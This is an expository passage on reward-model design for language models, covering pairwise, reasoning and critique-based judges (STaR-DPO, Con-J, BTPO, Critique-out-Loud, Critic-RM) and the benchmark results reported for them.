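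Still, when both models read one answer at a time, judges built on chat-trained models show no lead like the 6-point one in *GRAM*. That lead therefore most likely comes from reading the second answer, and perhaps from averaging over two orders. A scalar-style classifier that reads both answers would settle the question if it were trained on the same 400,000 pairs and from the same base model as the judge. PairRM is such a classifier, but Dong and colleagues report that it has 0.4 billion parameters, so comparing it with an 8B judge would mostly measure the difference in size.

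## Judging after written reasoning

A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict can redo a calculation or check an answer against each instruction in the prompt. A judge that outputs only a verdict token has no room to do this. Mahan and colleagues claim the largest benefit on unfamiliar data, reporting in their abstract that their generative models outperform Bradley-Terry models by 10 to 45%. Their comparison is also one of the fairer ones. Every model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same preference pairs, and the best judge learned from reasoning it had written itself, so its lead can't come from a teacher model.

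### Training a judge on its own reasoning

A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so it contains no reasoning to imitate. Mahan and colleagues address this with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method from 2022. The model reads a prompt and two answers, then writes its reasoning and a verdict. The verdict is checked against the label, and training makes judgments that reach the correct verdict more likely.

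In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The first answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the second lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained Llama model praises the second answer for its detail and picks it. The trained judge writes that the user asked for two species and the second answer names three, so it correctly picks the first.

There are two ways to learn from judgments like these. STaR-SFT (the letters stand for supervised fine-tuning) throws away the wrong judgment and trains on the correct one as ordinary text. STaR-DPO keeps both and applies direct preference optimization to them. If c is the input, j⁺ the correct judgment with its reasoning and j⁻ the incorrect one, the loss is

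loss = −log σ( β ln [π(j⁺ | c) / π_ref(j⁺ | c)] − β ln [π(j⁻ | c) / π_ref(j⁻ | c)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two judgments instead of two answers, with the implicit reward from the previous section as the score. Suppose training has made the correct judgment 1.5 times as likely as before and the incorrect judgment half as likely. With β = 1, the value used here, the gap between their scores is ln 3, the sigmoid of that gap is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The poor generalization of implicit rewards matters less here because this one isn't used to score answers. After training, the judge just writes its reasoning and verdict.

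Mahan and colleagues split each dataset into thirds. The model judges the first third and trains on the results, then the updated model does the same with the second third, and so on. The reasoning in each round therefore comes from a recent version of the same model.

### Two training sets and one benchmark

They ran the experiment once with 61,000 pairs about general instruction following from UltraFeedback, and once with pairs of multi-step solutions in maths, code and logic from UltraInteract. In the table, the figures for the two reasoning judges use a majority vote over 32 samples, and a dash marks a figure that the paper's text doesn't give.

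| Trained on | Tested on | Bradley-Terry | Single-token judge | Zero-shot reasoning judge | STaR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-back data | 73–74 | 73–74 | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| | RewardBench | – | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| UltraInteract | Held-back data | about 94 | – | 68.8 | 90.2 |
| | RewardBench, Reasoning | below 50 | 70.8 | 76.6 | 87.2 |
| | RewardBench, other categories | – | – | 78.0 | 75.0 |

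STaR-SFT did much worse than STaR-DPO. After UltraFeedback it scored 67.4% on held-back data, no better than the untrained judge. Training on UltraInteract did help, but the resulting 80.1% was still 10 points behind STaR-DPO. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found the same thing with a different base model and other data. Fine-tuning on correct judgments alone raised their judge's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over no training. They suggest that correct and incorrect judgments share much of their text. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for one pair and wrong for the next, so a model that imitates such sentences may pick up the phrasing without learning when it applies. In the DPO loss, wording shared by both judgments largely cancels out, so training concentrates on what differs.

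The Bradley-Terry model's overall RewardBench scores appear only in charts, but they can be roughly estimated from the abstract. It puts the trained judge 9 to 31% above the zero-shot judge in distribution. These percentages are evidently relative gains, not differences in points, since 73.9/67.8 is 1.09 and 90.2/68.8 is 1.31. If the 10 to 45% lead over the Bradley-Terry model is also relative, that model scored about 75% on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and about 55% after UltraInteract, which puts the trained judge ahead by about 7 points and 25 points.

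The 75% looks ordinary for a plain scalar model of this size and is close to the 8B baseline's result in *GRAM*. Dong and colleagues' scalar model scored 84.7, higher than STaR-DPO.

### What the judge could do before training

On RewardBench, the zero-shot judge, which uses no preference pairs, beats the Bradley-Terry model's estimated score in both experiments. The paper gives two figures for the judge, 75.2% and 77.8%, and the abstract's margins fit the second. After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO leads the Bradley-Terry model by 7 points, about 3 of which the judge already had without training. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored about 79% overall, the zero-shot judge 78% and the Bradley-Terry model about 55%, so nearly all of STaR-DPO's 25-point lead existed before training.

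The 45% figure mostly reflects how badly the scalar model did, so it is a poor measure of how much the judge learned from its labels. This fits the explanation suggested for single-token judges, that they keep a judging ability they already had.

Training did help in the subject it covered. On RewardBench's Reasoning items, UltraInteract training raised the judge's accuracy from 76.6% to 87.2%, even though the problems and the writers of the answers differed from those in the training data. This is the paper's best evidence that a reasoning judge can apply a learned skill to new data. However, accuracy on the other categories fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, so a developer who needs a judge for general chat would have done slightly better with the untrained model.

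Reasoning makes a large difference before training. When asked for an immediate verdict, the same Llama model scored 52.3% on UltraFeedback and 60.6% on RewardBench, not far above guessing. After training, the single-token judge matched STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback and came within 3 points of it on RewardBench. Most of the remaining gap comes from Safety, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. The two judges were comparable in the other three categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned when to refuse dangerous requests, and perhaps writing out its reasons helps it use that knowledge when judging. UltraFeedback is mostly about following instructions, so a model that relies on its labels would learn less about refusals.

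### One sample against 32

Voting improves the score by about as much as that gap. After the third round of training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO scored 82.6% on RewardBench with 32 votes and 79.2% with one sample, while the single-token judge scored 78.9%. With one sample, written reasoning therefore scored only 0.3 points higher than a bare verdict and used far more computation. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 74.4% on the whole benchmark with one sample and 79.2% with 32 votes.

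This slightly understates the reasoning judge's accuracy. Mahan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so the judge draws its words at random according to their probabilities, and some verdicts are wrong by chance. Suppose a judge faces four pairs and reaches the right verdict in 90, 80, 60 and 30% of its samples. One sample per pair gives an expected accuracy of 65%. A majority vote over enough samples gets the first three pairs right and the fourth wrong, which raises accuracy to 75%. Always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding) might recover some of this gain with only one sample per pair, but they don't report that test.

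Voting doesn't help when the judge is usually wrong, as on the fourth pair in the example, because more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. *Think-RM* (2025) reports that repeated sampling often fails to help generative reward models on nuanced tasks, and proposes longer reasoning instead. Papers in this literature commonly compare methods using different numbers of votes. For example, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots results for up to 8 samples for each method it compares, then extends only its own method to 32.

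### A Bradley-Terry model below chance

After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance on RewardBench's Reasoning items. Too little training is unlikely to be the reason, since the same model scored about 94% on held-out UltraInteract data. It must have learned a pattern that predicts the better answer in UltraInteract but the worse one in the Reasoning items.

The scalar model's errors may come from a preference for a certain style. If training on UltraInteract taught it to reward the tidy layout of machine-written solutions, it would repeatedly pick the wrong answer in RewardBench's maths items, where only the correct solutions are human-written. This is a guess that Mahan and colleagues don't test. A linear output layer doesn't make failure on these items inevitable, since Razin and colleagues' maths-trained scalar models got nearly all of them right, although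 their training and test sets may share some problems.

The scalar model may also have been easy to improve. The paper lists only one configuration for it, used on both datasets, and no regularized version. Someone who wanted a strong scalar baseline would probably have tried something else after seeing a score below 50%. I'd be wary of attributing the 25-point gap to scalar models in general, because half of it could disappear with another training set.

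### Reasoning from another writer

Mahan and colleagues also trained judges on reasoning produced with help. In one version, the writer of the reasoning knew the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. They call a judge trained on these explanations a rationalizer. In other versions, a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or GPT-4, wrote the first round of reasoning and the judge wrote the later rounds. The table gives RewardBench accuracy after each round on UltraFeedback, with 32 votes.

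| Reasoning used in training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, correct against incorrect (STaR-DPO) | 81.3 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Own, correct only (STaR-SFT) | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Written with the label known | 75.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama 70B in round 1, then own | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 in round 1, then own | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

The rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on held-out UltraFeedback data, at about 73%, but its RewardBench score fell with every round. The same pattern was stronger with UltraInteract, where held-out accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.8% over three rounds while RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.2%.

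The paper's hypothesis is that the training text was off-policy, meaning that the judge would not have written it. Training teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it. If another writer supplied those words, the judge learns to continue that writer's reasoning, but at test time it has to continue its own. It can reproduce the writer's style well enough on familiar prompts, but on new ones its reasoning drifts into text unlike anything it trained on.

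The GPT-4 row fits this, because accuracy recovered once the judge went back to its own reasoning. The Llama 70B row doesn't fit, because accuracy on RewardBench didn't fall in the first, off-policy round but did in the two rounds where the judge wrote its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues describe this as "somewhat worse generalization", which understates a fall of almost 14 points. The rationalizer also seems to have trained at 20 times STaR-DPO's learning rate, which could by itself make a model forget what it knew.

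Reasoning written with the label known has another problem. The writer starts from the conclusion, so the first sentence may already favour one answer. A judge that imitates this has to pick a side in its first few words, before it has checked anything, and then justify that choice. Such a judge would work much like a single-token judge. Results from voting give this explanation some support. After three rounds on UltraInteract, 32 votes improved STaR-DPO by 4.7 points on held-back data but the rationalizer by only 0.4, so the rationalizer's verdict hardly depended on which reasoning it sampled.

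### Con-J

In the same month, Ye, Li and colleagues published Con-J, a judge similar to STaR-DPO that is also trained with DPO on its own correct and incorrect judgments. They compared it with scalar models built from the same base, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and trained on the same commercial data, which comprised about 120,000 pairs of creative and other short texts, 50,000 of maths and 50,000 of code. All the tests in this table are in-distribution.

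| Model | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, reads one answer | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Scalar, reads both answers | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |

Only the lead in text creation is statistically significant. The second row shows a scalar classifier that reads both answers, a kind of model missing from *GRAM*. It did no better than the ordinary classifier, so on these data, seeing the second answer helps little in distribution. Whether it helps on unfamiliar data was not tested here.

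Con-J matches the scalar models only with hints. When a model samples eight judgments of one pair of answers, all eight may reach the same verdict, which leaves no opposing judgments to contrast. Ye, Li and colleagues therefore also tell the model which answer is better and have it write a judgment to match, then tell it the opposite and have it write another. Without these hints, Con-J scored lower than the scalar model in all three subjects, by 8 points in text creation and 7 in maths.

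This result does not necessarily contradict the rationalizer's failure, even though hinted judgments are also written with the answer known. The rationalizer also did well in distribution, and the ablation has no out-of-distribution test. A publicly released Con-J, trained on 80,000 open preference pairs, averaged 86.5% over the four RewardBench categories. The published comparison includes only other generative judges, so it doesn't show how a scalar model trained on those pairs would have done.

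Con-J's verdicts don't always seem to follow from its reasoning. GPT-4o graded Con-J's explanations at five points in training, and they became more accurate over time but less consistent with Con-J's verdicts. In one maths example, the first answer makes a subtraction error and the second is right. Con-J picks the second, but in its explanation it describes the first as "straightforward and accurate" and doesn't mention the error.

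Written reasoning made no difference on ordinary test data, but it helped in a test of bias, which is the clearest evidence for reasoning in either paper. Ye, Li and colleagues took maths pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution and planted a misleading clue in some of them. In the verbosity version, GPT-4o lengthened the correct solution by adding a rephrased copy of it, so that length predicted correctness. At test time, they padded the incorrect solution instead. Con-J was more robust to this reversal than the scalar model. When more than about a third of the training pairs carried the length clue, Con-J also beat a version of itself trained to give verdicts without reasoning. For a similar clue in formatting, the threshold was about a fifth.

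Their explanation is that a judge trained on explanations has to predict many words unrelated to the clue, which limits how much it learns to rely on the clue. That is plausible, and comparing Con-J with and without reasoning removes most other differences. However, the planted clue is much cruder than the biases in real preference data, and the experiment covers only maths.

### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

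*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to reasoning judges and also offers a repair. It compares scalar, single-token and reasoning judges trained on the same pairs from four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with no voting allowed. The three datasets cover helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and maths, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs each. The accuracies below are averages over the four base models.

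| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Single-token judge (the *GRAM* format) | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning judge, both answers, GRPO | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning judge, one answer, GRPO | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Reasoning judge, one answer, BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning method. The judge samples several judgments of the same input and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one. Training then makes it more likely to write the judgments whose reward is above the group's average. Judges trained this way did worse than the scalar model in every comparison and were close to guessing on maths.

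BTPO, the new method, has the judge read one answer, write its thoughts and then answer a question such as "Is this response good?". The answer's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over possible thoughts. If p⁺ is this average for the chosen answer and p⁻ for the rejected one, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) = σ(ln p⁺ − ln p⁻)

This is a Bradley-Terry model with ln p as the score, so a reward model can be generative and Bradley-Terry at once. The difficulty is that p is an average over every thought the judge might write. Differentiating the loss −log P gives

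gradient = −[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] · (∇ ln p⁺ − ∇ ln p⁻)

and BTPO estimates each part from a few samples, four per answer in these experiments.

In the boiling-point pair, with invented numbers, four thoughts about the correct answer lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.6. Four thoughts about the Celsius answer lead to 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The preference probability is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the factor in square brackets is 0.33. Within each answer, a thought's share of the update is proportional to its "Yes" probability. For the correct answer, the first thought gets 0.9/2.4, or 38%, and becomes more likely. For the Celsius answer, the thought that led to 0.7 gets 58% and becomes less likely, as it should, since it missed the error.

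The factor in square brackets is the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it already gets right have little influence. Feng and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to the lack of such a weight. When they removed the weight from BTPO on a 3B model, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.1% on maths and from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness.

BTPO beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of base model and dataset. Several of the margins are only 1 or 2 points, on test sets of 800 to 1,000 items, but the lead on maths averages 5 points. These are in-distribution tests, where STaR-DPO had at best matched scalar models and Con-J had a clear lead only in text creation. Feng and colleagues interpret the single-token judge's poor results as a sign that pairwise judging generalizes less well. Their tests can't show whether this is true on unfamiliar data,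 and *GRAM* also found the scalar model ahead in distribution.

The GRPO results need more caution. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning judges consistently outperform scalar models and ordinary generative ones. Its recipe trains the judge on structured reasoning distilled from other models before applying reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full ability. Feng and colleagues skipped that first stage. However, they also tested the released 7B *RM-R1* judge, which scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0% on their three datasets, against 67.9%, 58.7% and 84.5% for a scalar model trained on those datasets from the same base. Further training on their data barely changed the judge's scores.

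This judge's score of 55% on maths is surprisingly low, since the problems come from grade-school and competition sets and a 7B Qwen2.5 model can solve most of the grade-school ones itself. A mismatch in the prompt or output format seems at least as likely a cause as an inability to judge, particularly since Feng and colleagues attribute scores below 50%, which they round up to 50%, mainly to formatting errors. BTPO avoids this risk by reading the probability of "Yes" directly, whatever the judge has written before it.

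Another experiment tested whether the thoughts themselves improve performance. A scalar model that read thoughts written in advance by the untrained 3B model gained at most 0.9 points over one that read only the answers, while BTPO gained between 1.3 and 4.4. The thoughts therefore seem to help only after training has improved them. A "Yes" judge trained with the same loss but no thoughts would show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning and how much from the output format, but the paper doesn't include one.

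## Giving a scalar model written critiques to read

A hybrid design keeps the written analysis of a reasoning judge but replaces its text verdict with a scalar score. A language model (the critic) writes a critique c of an answer, and a scalar model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique and outputs a score r(x, y, c). Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques added to the input:

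loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, c⁺) − r(x, rejected, c⁻))

Here c⁺ is the critique of the chosen answer and c⁻ is the critique of the rejected one. The output layer and the loss are the same as in an ordinary scalar model, so any gain must come from the critiques. In the 2024 versions, the critic reads one answer at a time, so there is none of the side-by-side comparison that makes the *GRAM* results hard to interpret.

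### Six critics and three starting points

Ye and colleagues trained scalar models on 5,000 human preference pairs from conversations with a chatbot. Each pair had one annotator, who chose the better response and rated the size of the difference. The rating was "slightly better" for 86.6% of the pairs, so the annotators probably found many of the choices close.

Six language models then each wrote a short paragraph on the helpfulness and correctness of every answer. Their critiques of the same answer could conflict. For a prompt requesting uses for a paperclip, the annotator's preferred answer listed a few common ones. GPT-4 Turbo's critique named missing uses, such as ejecting a phone's SIM card. Llama 2 7B Chat's critique faulted the ideas for being general, while the critique from Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model made by Cohere, praised the list as creative and practical.

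The scalar models started from three checkpoints. Llama 2 7B and a 35-billion-parameter Command model had only been pretrained. The third, Command R, is the same Command model after further training by Cohere, which included a large amount of preference data. The critic that wrote the training critiques also wrote one for every test answer. The table gives the average of the four RewardBench category scores.

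| Critic | Llama 2 7B | Command 35B | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Critiques from nearly every critic helped the two pretrained checkpoints, and those from GPT-4 Turbo helped most. On Command R, five of the six critics, including Command R itself, lowered the RewardBench average, while GPT-4 Turbo raised it by 0.9 points. Critiques from Command R+ cut Command R's accuracy on Reasoning from 90.3% to 72.8%. On PandaLM, a separate set of 762 general instructions, Command R scored 63.4% without critiques and no higher than 54.7% with them. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R's earlier preference training had already taught it to judge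 answers, so critiques had less to add. That explains a small gain better than a loss of more than 8 points. Perhaps the added text also disrupted a skill Command R had learned on answers alone.

In the scores behind these averages, the Command 35B model without critiques got 24.9% on Chat, supposedly the easy category, and 69.3% on Chat Hard. The columns are not swapped, though they look it, since 24.9% is exactly 89 of the 358 Chat items and 69.3% is 316 of the 456 Chat Hard items. Ye and colleagues also remark that Chat accuracy is often below chance with 5,000 pairs. A preference for short, plain answers could produce this pattern, because the wrong answers in Chat Hard are often more attractive on the surface.

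A scalar model given GPT-4 Turbo's critiques benefits from GPT-4 Turbo's judgment, so its score should be compared with GPT-4 Turbo's own. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 86.0 on RewardBench as a zero-shot judge. The best scalar model in the table scores 70.4. A developer able to pay for GPT-4 Turbo critiques of every test answer would have gotten much better results by using GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the answers directly.

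Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than transfer knowledge from the critic. As evidence, they had Command R+ rate each answer from 0 to 10, and it scored 6.7% on Reasoning, much lower than the scalar models. But most of its errors were ties, where it gave both answers the same rating. Writing a critique first raised its score to 36.9% by breaking many of the ties. The increase supports the value of written analysis, but the scores are a poor measure of Command R+'s knowledge.

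### Where the 40-pair estimate comes from

To measure how many extra training pairs critiques can replace, Ye and colleagues trained the Command 35B model without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs and plotted the RewardBench average against the number of pairs. They then looked for the point on this curve that matched each model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques. Models trained with critiques from Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat matched about 62,000 pairs without critiques, and the model trained with critiques from Command R+ matched about 90,000. The model trained with GPT-4 Turbo critiques scored above the whole curve, so matching it would take more than 200,000 pairs without critiques, which is more than 40 times as many.

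The ratio is therefore about 12 for two of the critics, 18 for Command R+ and at least 40 for GPT-4 Turbo. It counts human preference pairs and nothing else. Each pair carries two critiques, so the value per critique is half as large, about 20 pairs for GPT-4 Turbo. The critiques also have to be paid for at test time. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, needs 16 new critiques for every prompt, whereas a developer who collects 200,000 labels pays for them once. (The next section adds up what the teacher models contribute.)

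The estimate also depends on the starting checkpoint. Command R scored 69.5 with 5,000 preference pairs without critiques, higher than the Command 35B model scored with GPT-4 Turbo critiques. Cohere's earlier preference data improved the scalar model more than critiques from the best critic did.

Two models with the same average score can also differ widely by category. With more training data, accuracy on Chat rose to about 91%, while accuracy on Chat Hard fell. The model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques got 38.3% on Chat. Its average matches that of a model trained on 200,000 plain pairs only because higher scores in other categories make up for this, so the two are not interchangeable as reward models for a chatbot.

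For Command R+, Ye and colleagues trained with critiques at all four sizes. The advantage was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had disappeared by about 200,000. On Reasoning, critiques at first added more than 10 points but the gap later closed, while on Chat Hard the models with critiques stayed ahead at every size. They also report that the benefit of strong critiques persists at 200,000 pairs, but they base this on comparing a model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques to one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. They didn't train on 200,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques, so the experiment doesn't show how much a strong critic adds when labels are plentiful.

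### A model that writes its own critiques

A separate critic is inconvenient, since the reward model can't work without it. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, put both jobs in one network, which keeps its language-modelling head for writing and gets a new scalar head for scoring. Training takes three steps:

1. A teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every training answer, and the model learns to imitate these critiques.
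2. The model writes its own critique ĉ of every training answer, and these replace the teacher's.
3. The model trains on the new critiques with a joint loss, the Bradley-Terry loss on r(x, y, ĉ) plus λ times the ordinary text-prediction loss on ĉ.

The second term in the joint loss keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. The teacher also chose the better answer in every pair, so the experiment used no human labels. The ordinary scalar model trained on the same labels without the critiques.

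Critique-out-Loud beat the ordinary scalar model on RewardBench by 4.65 points when both started from Llama-3-8B and by 5.84 points when both started from Llama-3-70B. In best-of-16 sampling, the responses it chose also had a higher win rate, by 1.84 points for the 8B model and 0.89 points for the 70B model. Llama-3.1-405B judged those responses and had also written the critiques that Critique-out-Loud learned to imitate, so it may have favored that model more than human judges would.

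Replacing the teacher's critiques in step 2 was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar head on the teacher's critiques instead, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. The drop for the 8B model exceeds its entire gain from critiques.

An invented example shows how the mismatch can cause an error. Suppose the teacher's critiques report an error in 98% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. A scalar head trained on them learns to add ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, to the log-odds that an answer is right when its critique reports no error. The student's critiques report an error in only 70% of wrong answers and in 20% of right ones, so a student critique that reports no error should add only ln(0.80/0.30), or 1.0. Suppose the student's critique misses the Celsius mistake in the boiling-point answer, and the answer's own text lowers the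 log-odds by 2. The head trained on the teacher's critiques gets 3.9 − 2 = 1.9 and accepts the answer, while a head trained on the student's critiques gets 1.0 − 2 = −1.0 and rejects it.

Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores helped very little. With up to 16 critiques, accuracy improved only on Reasoning, by at most 0.70 points, and the gains there were consistent only on problems with one- or two-sentence answers. For longer answers, accuracy dropped with more than eight critiques. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge had gained more than 3 points from voting, so a single critique seems to be enough for a scalar head but not for a text verdict.

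### Filtering critiques with the preference labels

Critique-out-Loud needs a teacher model, but the strongest available model has no stronger one to learn from. Yu and colleagues therefore designed Critic-RM, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct learns from its own critiques. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a rating from 1 to 10. A pair is dropped from training unless the average rating is higher for the answer that the human label marks as chosen than for the rejected one. The same model then improves the remaining critiques, either by summarizing them or by rating them and keeping the best two.

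Yu and colleagues also shift training from critique writing to scoring, because a model benefits from seeing many critiques but a scalar head tends to overfit if it trains on the same pairs more than once. In the first pass, the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, the weight on critique writing falls from 1 to 0.1 and the weight on the Bradley-Terry loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Reversing this order lowered accuracy.

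All the trained models in the next table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same preference pairs, with one critique per answer. CrossEval tests combinations of skills such as coding with reasoning, QA Feedback contains long answers to questions, and SHP contains preferences from Reddit. A dash marks a test that was not run.

| Model | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
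| Zero-shot judge | 84.0 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Scalar | 86.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Scalar, critiques as in Ye and colleagues | 87.3 | – | – | – |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Critic-RM, summaries | 89.6 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 90.5 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

Critic-RM leads the scalar model by 3.2 to 4.1 points on RewardBench (the paper reports this as a relative gain of 3.7 to 4.7%) and by 1 to 5 points on the other three tests. Most of the RewardBench lead comes from Safety, where the scalar model scored 83.8% and both versions of Critic-RM scored about 94%. Written reasoning also helped Mahan and colleagues' judge most on Safety.

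Some of the gain may come from the filter, which removes pairs on which Llama's ratings disagree with the annotator. Some of those labels are presumably wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the baselines as trained on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the scalar model was trained on the data before or after filtering. Critic-RM did noticeably worse when they removed the filter, especially on Chat Hard, but the filter could have helped by improving the critiques or by removing wrong labels.

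In the Critic-RM data-efficiency experiment, each method was trained on 10, 30, 50 and 100% of the labelled data. Critic-RM reportedly needed only 10% to surpass the standard reward model. If that means the standard model trained on all the data, Critic-RM needed at most a tenth as many labels. But Critic-RM started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which already scores 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge with no preference training. The standard model scores 86.4, so Critic-RM's labels had to add only about 2.4 points. On CrossEval and QA Feedback, the untrained judge already beats the standard model.

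The other methods gained much less here than in their original papers. Critique-out-Loud beat a scalar model by 5.8 points when Ankner and colleagues started from a 70B base model, but by 1.2 points when Yu and colleagues rebuilt it on a chat-trained one. Critiques supplied from outside added 0.9 points, the same small gain that GPT-4 Turbo had given Command R. Although the datasets also differ, the papers show a fairly consistent pattern in which critiques help a scalar model most when its base has had little training beyond next-word prediction. Few developers would now start from such a base.

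### What makes a critique useful

Ye and colleagues also graded the critics, using GPT-4's critiques as the reference. Precision is the share of a critique's statements that are factual, and recall is the share of the reference's points that it covers. Mixtral had the best combined score of the five other critics, yet its critiques raised the Command 35B model's average by only 1.1 points. Command R+ had the highest precision, 0.77, and was the most useful of the five on both pretrained checkpoints. With so few critics, this is only a hint that precision matters more than recall, but it makes sense that a false complaint would do more harm than a missing one.

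A critic doesn't have to be very good to help a weak scalar model. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark of critique writing, rates most critiques by Llama 2 70B Chat as low quality and almost none by GPT-4 Turbo. Critiques from Llama 2 70B Chat still added about 3 points on each pretrained checkpoint.

Later attempts to reproduce the benefit have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues built a Critique-out-Loud model and a Bradley-Terry model from Gemma-2-27B, and the two models averaged 68.7 and 68.6 respectively across four benchmarks. The critique model scored 5.5 points higher on RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness, but 4.3 points lower on PPE Correctness, where the task is to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and one would have expected critiques to help most.

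Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, found that reward models that judge answers about images did clearly worse with critiques. They trained several kinds of reward model from the same 7B base model on the same 200,000 or so preference pairs, with GPT-4o supplying the critiques. On one benchmark the plain scalar model scored 75.6 and the critique model 62.8. On another the averages were nearly equal, 64.5 and 63.9, because the critique model's large lead on safety and bias (78.5 against 42.9) offset its losses in most other categories. The paper gives overall scores of 70.0 and 60.4, but the second should be about 63 if it is the mean of the two benchmarks, as the overall score is for every other model in the comparison.

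They blame poor critiques, and note that the original version of this design, *MM-RLHF* (2025), did slightly better with critiques written by people. The MM-RLHF training recipe suggests another cause. The scalar head learns from the reference critiques, but at test time it reads critiques the model wrote itself. The same mismatch lowered Critique-out-Loud's score by up to 5.6 points. If the re-test copied the recipe, better critiques from GPT-4o might not have helped.

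Human critiques seem to be at least as good as the best synthetic ones, but they are expensive. In a small early trial, Ye and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy with human critiques than with GPT-4 Turbo's. A reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of its critiques, since a flawed critique can precede a correct verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to train generative reward models, therefore measures critique quality separately. A language model breaks each critique into single claims, leaving out any bare verdict, so that the claims can be compared with those in human critiques.

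### Training the critic for its reader

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic for helping a separate scalar model predict the human ranking. None of the methods above does this. Critique-out-Loud trains its critic to imitate a teacher, and Critic-RM keeps critiques whose ratings agree with the labels. In the 2026 method, the critic reads all the answers to a prompt and writes criteria, an evaluation and a rating for each answer. The scalar model then reads this text and scores the answers. The critic's reward is log p(y | x, z), the log-probability that the scalar model assigns to the human ranking y when given the critic's text z. For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed.

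For example, the scalar model might give the correct ranking of the boiling-point pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 after reading each of four critiques. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20, with a mean of −0.51. As in GRPO, each critique's update depends on how far its reward is from the mean, which is +0.41, +0.29, 0 and −0.69. The last critique becomes less likely even if its written ratings were right, because the scalar model favored the wrong ranking after reading it. The scalar model keeps training on the critic's latest text, which avoids the mismatch between teacher and student critiques.

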